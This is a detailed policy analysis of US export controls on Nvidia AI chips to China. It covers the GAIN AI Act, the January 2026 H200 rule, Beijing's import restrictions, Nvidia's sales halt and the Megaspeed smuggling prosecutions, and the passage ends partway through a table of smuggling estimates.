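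The first two conditions give American buyers a right of first refusal, meaning they can buy the chips before the seller completes a sale to anyone else. The two waiting periods could add six weeks to a sale. BIS could still reject an application that included the certificate.

If several American companies wanted the same chips, the seller would choose among them, because the bill bars officials from doing so. The seller would not have to publish prices, customers' names, contract terms or delivery schedules.

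Under the bill, a backlog exists only if an American company has a purchase order, contract or other ordinary commercial document that gives the quantity, price and delivery time, and the seller cannot deliver within "commercially standard" production and delivery times. Nvidia could therefore have billions of dollars of unfilled orders and no backlog in the bill's sense, as long as it was delivering on a normal schedule.

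### An offer of 100,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia offers 100,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company for $27,000 each. American companies request 60,000 of them and complete their purchases on time, which leaves 40,000 for the Chinese buyer. If everyone pays the same price, Nvidia's revenue is still $2.7 billion. So far, the bill has only changed who gets the chips and delayed the sale.

Suppose Nvidia is also late delivering 20,000 B200s, a more powerful Blackwell chip, to an American customer. The two chips compete for the same memory and production lines, so BIS might consider them comparable. If it does, Nvidia has a backlog and cannot sign the certificate. Its exports fall from 40,000 chips to zero, although no American company asked for those 40,000.

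S. 3150 would block the entire H200 sale to China, whatever the size of the backlog. Each B200 needs eight stacks of memory and each H200 needs six, so the late order requires 160,000 stacks, as many as about 26,700 H200s contain. A rule that redirected only the missing memory would leave about 13,300 H200s for China. If Nvidia had finished the H200s months earlier, blocking the sale would not free any memory for the B200s.

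A right of first refusal reduces exports only by the number of chips that Americans buy, but adding the backlog test amounts to a ban whenever the seller is behind on orders for any comparable chip. The ban lasts as long as the shortage does. The 12-month forecast could extend it, because a seller that had caught up would still have to rule out falling behind again as a result of the export.

How often this happened would depend on guidance that BIS would have to write within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The bill does not define "comparable," and Nvidia could argue that the B200, with more than twice the H200's TPP, is not comparable to it. Nvidia could also argue that if every chipmaker takes a year to deliver, a year is the commercial standard, so even a severe shortage would produce no backlog. An administration that wanted to approve sales could accept both arguments.

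The forecast would be harder to evade, because the seller must consider what it has told investors. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted at least $1 trillion in sales of its newest chips through 2027 and added that "we are going to be short." After that statement, Nvidia would struggle to certify that using scarce capacity for a Chinese order would not delay American ones.

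### An exemption for American cloud companies

S. 3150 would also have made it easier for some American companies to put chips in data centers abroad. A "trusted United States person" would not have needed certain licenses to send chips to countries other than countries of concern, provided it kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, submit to annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

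These terms favor large American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The Emirati company G42 could not qualify, nor could an American start-up with most of its chips abroad. When Banks introduced S. 3150, exporters still needed licenses to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. The bill would have let a trusted American company open a data center there without a license while its Emirati competitors waited for approval.

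The terms were also more generous than those of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. An American company with a million chips could have put only 70,000 of them in the Emirates under that rule, but up to 500,000 under S. 3150.

### From amendment to defeat

Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had filed an earlier version in September 2025 as an amendment to the defense bill. Punchbowl News' *Inside the Hill's chips clashes* reported that the amendment surprised much of the technology industry in Washington when it appeared in the bill. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the amendment was partly a response to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

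The September text, published in the Congressional Record's *SA 3714*, was stricter. It required licenses for exports to every country outside certain groups of US partners, with no exemption for trusted companies. It also required sellers to disclose the price and quantity of each planned sale to a country of concern, and BIS to build a website where American buyers could see the offers. A nonbinding passage called for the government to deny export licenses for all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which would have blocked H200 exports even if no American buyer wanted the chips.

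Banks gained an ally that month in Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, according to a National Review article excerpted by Banks's office in *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the bill. The administration worried that the bill would undermine a plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

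The Senate passed the defense bill by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* reported that the GAIN AI Act was in a package of amendments that leaders considered noncontroversial. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported the act. The House had already passed a defense bill without it. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed a similar measure there, but it never reached a floor vote, according to Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips*.

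The bill divided the technology industry between chip buyers and sellers. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Amazon also supported it. The bill would have given cloud companies priority access to scarce chips and taken away some of Nvidia's freedom to choose its customers. Amazon and Microsoft also liked the changes made after September, according to Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025).

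By mid-November, the White House was asking House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other lawmakers to oppose the bill, Axios reported. Huang came to the Capitol on December 3 and told reporters outside the House speaker's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI." That week, negotiators left the measure out of the final defense bill. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, called the decision a major lobbying win for Nvidia.

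Like the GAIN AI Act, the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology, was in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's. Negotiators kept investment restrictions in the final text, according to MeriTalk. They were evidently willing to accept a measure on China that only the Senate had passed, so the House's omission cannot by itself explain why the GAIN AI Act failed. Opposition from Nvidia and the White House is a better explanation, though the two are hard to separate because Huang had persuaded senior officials that selling to China was good for the United States.

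On December 8, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China.

### Were American buyers short of chips?

Nvidia mainly objected that the bill tried to solve "a problem that does not exist." Its spokesperson told Reuters, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell made the same argument for CSIS, citing White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that chips were plentiful.

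Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that electricity was increasingly the limit on AI in the United States. It quoted Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said in October that the company had been short of space or power, not processors. Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, but both supported the bill that the essay criticized.

Supporters said that advanced chips were in short supply. The September amendment stated that Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips, though it gave no figures. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because supply was limited, every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use, according to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Banks said he was "very suspicious"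 of Nvidia's opposition, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. After all, if no American customer was waiting, Nvidia could have truthfully certified that it had no backlog.

The best evidence came after the bill's defeat, in the Institute for Progress study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It found only weak public evidence that selling H200s already in stock would leave fewer chips for Americans. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 of them in late 2025, and American customers mostly wanted newer chips. Nvidia's denial is therefore fairly credible for these H200s.

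Making new H200s, however, required manufacturing capacity that was in short supply. All three major memory makers had sold their high-bandwidth memory capacity through 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometer production was three times what the company could supply. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly shifted capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which is direct evidence that the two chips compete for capacity.

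IFP estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay up to 75,000 B200s, since six stacks of memory are three-quarters of what a B200 needs. With both chips' speeds measured at 8 bits, in trillions of operations a second, the ratio of the computing power that Americans lose to what China gains from each H200 would be:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 4{,}500}{1{,}979} \approx 1.7$$

This is an upper estimate for the B200, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase production. It also describes a delay, so Americans would eventually get their chips. But the estimate supports Carson's argument as long as memory is scarce, and it explains why a company might be short of Blackwells while Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of unsold H200s.

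### Prices, paperwork and protectionism

Brookings also warned that a right of first refusal would weaken American sellers in negotiations. A Chinese company has less reason to spend months negotiating an order if an American company can take the chips at the last minute. This concern applies to both versions of the bill, though it matters little when other customers are already waiting for the same production capacity. Public notices could also reveal what a seller was willing to accept, which would help foreign chipmakers bid against it. That concern applies mainly to the September version, since S. 3150 lets sellers keep their prices private.

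Sellers would also take a legal risk by signing the certificate. A shortage that was hard to predict can look obvious a year later, and a delay at TSMC or a memory maker could cause a backlog that Nvidia could not prevent. The ban on better terms for foreigners raises a similar problem, because whether China got a better price depends on which American customer BIS chooses for the comparison. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 for an H200 was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American buyers paid online, but some customers could get the chip for as little as $17,000, according to IFP.

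Howell expected the extra paperwork to slow deliveries to both American and foreign customers. This is plausible for foreign customers, given the two 15-day periods and the license review that follows. The effect on American customers is less clear, because S. 3150 would not require a license for sales within the United States.

Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* and CSIS both argued that the bill had more to do with helping American chip buyers than with security. Reason cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York research that found export controls had cut the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. But that figure comes from earlier controls, and a priority rule should cost suppliers less because it lets them find American buyers at the same price.

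The charge of protectionism is partly right. The certificate depends on American demand for a chip, not on what the chip could do for China's military. If American companies lost interest in a powerful older chip, the seller could certify that no American buyer was waiting for it, and only the ordinary license review could keep it out of China. Banks and his allies wanted to slow China's AI development, but their bill could do so reliably only during a shortage. A passage in the September amendment opposed all sales of the most powerful chips, regardless of American demand, but it was nonbinding and S. 3150 left it out.

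Nvidia and Howell also compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule. The comparison fits the September amendment best, because it would have required licenses for much of the world. S. 3150 applied its new license requirement and certificate only to countries of concern and companies based there.

### How the January 2026 rule compares

The H200 rule that BIS released on January 13, 2026, includes certifications about American supply that resemble the ones in S. 3150:

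| Issue | S. 3150 | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal | Public notice and at least 15 business days for American buyers | None |
| Current orders | No American backlog for the chip or a comparable one | The export must not delay American orders for any of the seller's advanced chips |
| Production capacity | No foreseeable backlog or loss of critical capacity for 12 months | No diversion of foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users, with no time limit |
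| Price | No better terms for foreign buyers | None |
| Protected buyers | American companies and individuals | Customers in the United States buying for use there |
| No certificate | BIS must deny the license | Presumption of denial |

Under S. 3150, an existing backlog of current orders blocks the sale, whatever caused it. Under the January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the test is whether the export itself would delay those orders. In the earlier example, S. 3150 could block the sale of 40,000 H200s from a warehouse because Nvidia was late with its B200s. The January rule would probably let BIS consider the sale, since holding back finished chips would not speed up the B200s. If Nvidia had to make the 40,000 H200s with memory that the B200s needed, both the bill and the rule would block the sale.

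The rule is broader in other respects. It covers delays to any of the seller's advanced chips, including gaming cards, and its foundry capacity test also protects other companies' customers. An H200 order that took TSMC capacity from Google's AI chips could fail that test even if every Nvidia customer got its order on time.

Without a public notice, though, American buyers may not find out that chips are available until the seller has shipped them. BIS has to rely on the seller's data or ask customers and manufacturers. The rule also doesn't specify how to decide when an export takes capacity from Americans, which leaves BIS as much discretion as it would have had under S. 3150.

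The day after the rule's release, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Nvidia would have to make the rest with memory that was already scarce, so he doubted sellers could meet the requirement. If BIS applied the requirement strictly, the rule would be close to a ban on newly made H200s, as S. 3150 would have been.

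### Did the bill shape the rule?

In March 2026, Banks told a technology forum that the Commerce Department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into the rule, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026). In July, his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) made the narrower claim that the rule included the bill's "core principles." The narrower claim is easier to defend because the rule omits the bill's public notice, 15-day periods and price condition.

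Moolenaar's letter also likened the certification to the GAIN AI Act, but he had sponsored the House version and had his own reasons to see its influence. IFP wrote that the supply condition reflected congressional efforts, including the bill. It cited statements by members of Congress but none by anyone who had worked on the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given a different account of the rule's origin. The rule doesn't mention the bill, and the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented it as following from Trump's December 8 announcement. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise described the rule as formalizing the administration's policies.

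BIS may still have borrowed from the bill, since it had little reason to credit one that the White House had just helped defeat. The timing and the similar treatment of production capacity make some influence likely. But officials could have reached the same idea independently, since putting American buyers first was an obvious answer to critics of the H200 sales. No public evidence from inside the administration settles the question.

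Banks still wanted a law because BIS can drop its certifications as quickly as it adopted them. He was promoting S. 3150 again in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). He later turned to the AI Overwatch Act, which would write similar supply conditions into law. That act was in the next defense bill by December 9, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

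## The H200 license, granted in Washington and limited in Beijing

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the decision followed Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that autumn and months of lobbying by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. But Chinese companies also needed their own government's permission to import the chips, and over the next eleven months Beijing granted permission far more sparingly than Washington did.

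### What the January rule allows

BIS put the new policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The bureau now reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Case-by-case review |
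|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The MI325X falls just under both limits, so BIS probably set them with that chip in mind. The limit on memory bandwidth closes the gap that the H20 had exposed in the 2023 rule, which had no such limit.

A chip that passes both tests still has to meet other conditions. Besides the certifications about American supply, some of which resemble those in the GAIN AI Act, the rule sets a cap. The total TPP of any one chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that model shipped to customers for use in the United States since it went on sale there. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the cap works out as a limit on units:

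$$\text{H200s for China} \le 0.5 \times \text{H200s shipped for US use}$$

To fill the reported Chinese orders for more than two million H200s, Nvidia would first have had to ship four million to American customers. The cap also stops growing once Americans switch to newer chips, because only sales of the same model raise it. It also discourages Nvidia from repeating its H20 strategy, since a chip designed only for China would have no American sales and so a cap of zero.

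The seller must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no organization on the Entity List is part of the deal or will get remote access. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its customers' identities. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS said it would routinely check what sellers certify. But much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and an American exporter has few ways to find out what a data center in China is running.

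The policy covers only buyers located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad.

### A tariff on chips passing through

Case-by-case review also applies only to chips shipped from the United States. BIS presumes denial for shipments to China from any other country, so an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer such as Tencent has to go to the United States first and then back across the Pacific.

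During the stop in the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that each shipment matches the specifications in the license application. It may test a sample instead of every chip. The lab must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller.

The government also collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States. Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, the day before the BIS rule took effect, in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

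The tariff applies to imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, but the proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, start-ups, research, repairs, government, and most consumer and industrial uses. That leaves mainly chips that the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes as "not intended for use in the United States." The proclamation also rules out "drawback," the refund importers can usually claim when they re-export goods. Otherwise, Nvidia could have recovered nearly all of the tariff.

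The tariff is a share of the value declared at the border, which may be less than the price in China. If an H200 enters the United States at a declared value of $20,000, the tariff is $5,000. If Nvidia then sells the chip to a Chinese company for $27,000, the US government receives 18.5% of the sale price, less than the 25% that Trump announced.

The government may have taxed the import instead of the export for legal reasons, though the proclamation does not give any. Critics had objected that the earlier deal for 15% of H20 sales violated the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the Export Control Reform Act's ban on license fees. A direct tax on H200 exports would have been even harder to defend, because the licensed chips leave from the United States and not from Taiwan. An import tariff avoids both bans, at least in form.

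A court could still treat the tariff as a tax on exports, because it falls almost entirely on goods that are about to leave the country. The tariff also fits its stated purpose poorly. According to the proclamation, the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts the imports that American data centers depend on. It might encourage some domestic production, since it would not apply to an H200 made in Arizona, but only of chips that Nvidia planned to sell abroad.

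### Beijing's own licenses

Chinese companies need approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, for each purchase of H200s. For months the agency approved almost no purchases, and Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

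By May 2026, when Trump and Xi held a summit, Washington had licensed H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers now had licenses. At about the same time, a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped.

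Beijing had begun to relent by then. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

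Software and reliability are more likely than the chips' specifications to explain why Beijing divided the work this way. A training run can tie thousands of chips together for weeks, so one fault can hold up all of them. A company can run a finished model on many separate servers, and if one fails, the others keep running. The specifications don't explain the division, since Huawei's Ascend 910C trails the H200 by more in memory bandwidth, which matters most in inference, than in calculating speed.

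ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware in August. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 for each buyer, but Beijing wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland and directed companies to Hong Kong.

Hong Kong is unusual because it can satisfy both governments. BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020, so a Chinese company with a data center there can get case-by-case review. Beijing treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland. Engineers in Shenzhen could still use them remotely.

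But the city doesn't have enough electricity for that many chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, and ten companies with full allowances would need 700 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of each server. Beijing's condition therefore limited both where Chinese companies could put H200s and how many they could use.

The two governments' controls differed on almost every point:

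| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | BIS | National Development and Reform Commission |
| Quantity | Reportedly up to 100,000 per company; no more than half of US shipments in total | Reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| Use | No military or weapons use | Training, with Chinese chips preferred for inference |
| Location | China, including Hong Kong, or Macau | Mostly outside the mainland |
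| Charge | 25% tariff | None reported |

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing had still not approved imports on a large scale.

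H200 prices in mainland China rose sharply. At the end of October, a seller offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or over $800,000, according to one of Reuters's sources. That was about three times the price a year earlier, when the United States still banned H200 sales to China. More expensive memory and growing demand probably explain part of the increase. But if Beijing had let in the chips that Washington had licensed, the extra supply should have pushed prices down.

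### What Nvidia sold before it stopped

Nvidia shipped its first licensed H200s to China in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. They made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200.

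That was 40 times Nvidia's total H20 revenue under the August 2025 licenses, but only 2.1% of the company's revenue for the quarter, which was $115.8 billion according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In the spring of 2025, before the U.S. government required a license for the H20, Nvidia had expected to sell about $8 billion of H20s in a single quarter.

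At the reported Chinese price of $27,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, and the tariff on them would have been at most $600 million. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost $16.2 billion at the same price, about five times Nvidia's total sales under the H200 licenses in the two quarters. Nvidia had therefore probably not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, though Reuters did not report who owned them.

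On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-center products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. She also left such sales out of the company's forecast, but that alone would have been weak evidence of a halt, because Nvidia's previous forecast also assumed no data-center computing revenue from China, and the company then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there.

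Several explanations are plausible. Beijing was keeping most of the chips out, so sending more might only have added to the stock in Hong Kong. Kress had taken over the week before, after a scandal forced Huang out, and Washington was scrutinizing the company more closely. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk.

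Nvidia could afford to stop selling H200s to China. Kress pointed to a backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia can use the capacity it no longer needs for H200s to help fill those orders. But the chips already in Hong Kong would be hard to redirect, because American customers mostly want newer models.

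### Dependence or relief

Supporters of the sales want to keep Chinese developers on American technology. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." As with the Gulf deals, the reasoning is that switching away from Nvidia is expensive and that Washington can threaten to cut off later supplies. When a Chinese company buys H200s instead of Huawei's chips, Huawei also loses revenue and the chance to learn from solving a large customer's problems.

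Opponents reply that the sales relieve China's main shortage, compute. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have the same combined TPP as about 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

The disagreement depends largely on whether production or demand limits Chinese chipmakers. As long as their factories can't meet demand, imports mostly add to China's compute, as opponents fear. Once the factories can make more than customers want to buy, imports start to replace Chinese chips, and the case for selling improves.

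Beijing has acted as if imports could take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Officials have steered inference work toward those companies, which they would have little reason to do if the companies were certain to sell everything they made, except to prepare for higher output later. According to Technopolis News, Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

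This supports Huang's premise that Chinese companies would become dependent on Nvidia if they could buy freely. It also weakens his case for the sales, because Chinese officials want to avoid that dependence and can do so by rationing imports. Nvidia cannot take much business from Huawei if Beijing decides how many H200s Huawei's customers may buy. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the August deliveries had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the Chinese market.

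Rationing also lets Beijing approve H200s for training, where they help most, while leaving much of the inference market to Chinese chipmakers. An American policy meant to create dependence could instead ease China's training bottleneck, the one that most concerns American opponents of the sales. How much it eases depends on how many chips Beijing lets in.

In practice, Beijing let in few H200s. If Chinese leaders had considered compute their most urgent problem, they would probably not have left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong. Their restraint suggests that they gave more weight to self-sufficiency, but it doesn't show that the chips were of little use. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, which made the H200s easier to refuse. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips or better terms.

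Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's hardware. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Reuters also reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese projects worth over $3 billion built around Nvidia's restricted processors (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI*, 2026). That total includes planned projects and the cost of buildings and power systems, so it overstates what companies spent on chips. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments, so demand for Nvidia's chips extended to parts of the Chinese state.

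Private companies and the central government have different reasons to care about the shortage. ByteDance loses users to a competitor if it can't train a good model this year. The planning agency doesn't have to pay 6 million yuan for a server, and it can accept slower progress now if Huawei's chips improve enough to replace Nvidia's in several years.

Nvidia's halt gives Beijing another reason for caution. Companies that had planned to use H200s lost a source of chips without explanation, much as H20 customers had in April 2025. Shortly before the halt, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) reported that analysts thought Huang's departure could put short-term pressure on Chinese AI companies but speed up the development of Chinese chips. Repeated interruptions also make dependence harder to create, because a buyer that expects to lose access has reason to accept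 a slower chip from a more reliable supplier.

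## Megaspeed, smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese companies can use advanced Nvidia chips without waiting for either government to license a sale, by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in another country's data centers. Renting was largely legal until November 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, is at the center of the dispute over smuggling. US prosecutors allege that it also helped get servers to China.

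### What prosecutors allege

In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. On December 8, it added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, as a defendant, according to the department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The department said one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

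Shao's alleged partners worked for Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Shao and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025.

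Diversion generally works by putting an acceptable buyer's name on an order meant for someone else. In this case, prosecutors say the defendants hid their real customers behind a pass-through company and showed inspectors "dummy" servers after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

The amount that reached China is uncertain even in the prosecutors' account. The March indictment alleged a conspiracy to sell $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which then sent $510 million worth to China, according to the NBC News report *Three men charged with illegally smuggling advanced AI chips into China*. News reports often give the larger figure as the value of the whole alleged scheme. If an eight-chip server costs $350,000, $2.5 billion buys about 57,000 chips and $510 million about 12,000.

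Neither figure shows how many servers were for Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports the most specific allegation, that Liaw asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through another company and told him the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips each, those servers would hold more than 8,000 chips, but the alleged request does not prove that any were delivered.

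Other cases are similar but smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three defendants who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand.

### The denials

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. In December 2025, it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia said the smuggling claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked."

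Nvidia's conduct fits poorly with that statement. It put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to Oreskovic (2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The alleged use of dummy servers is another reason for caution about inspections that found no problems, though prosecutors have not publicly said that anyone staged dummy servers at Megaspeed's own sites.

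US officials suspect that Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025, has links to Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government's denials have mainly addressed this accusation. A foreign ministry spokesman called a report about it "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed for fraud and for misleading its suppliers.

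### Why the scandal changed the politics

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The Associated Press reported that Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

The affair matters to export policy mainly because Washington had relied on Nvidia's word. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). But he said Nvidia had complied with the rules and had found no evidence against Megaspeed, and he promised to investigate further. Nvidia has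 since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

Huang also testified that diversion was hard to stop because it probably involved a "customer's customer's customer." That description is fair, since Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and may never deal with the company that uses them. This long chain of buyers is also a reason for checks that don't depend on what each buyer tells the next. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that Congress had a "developing consensus" for limiting exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

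### How many chips, and at what price

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, extrapolated from the available evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about undetected cases.

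In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. A server with eight B200s sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), roughly 50% more than in the United States. At the top price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips.

| Source | Period | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
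|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Not given in dollars | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
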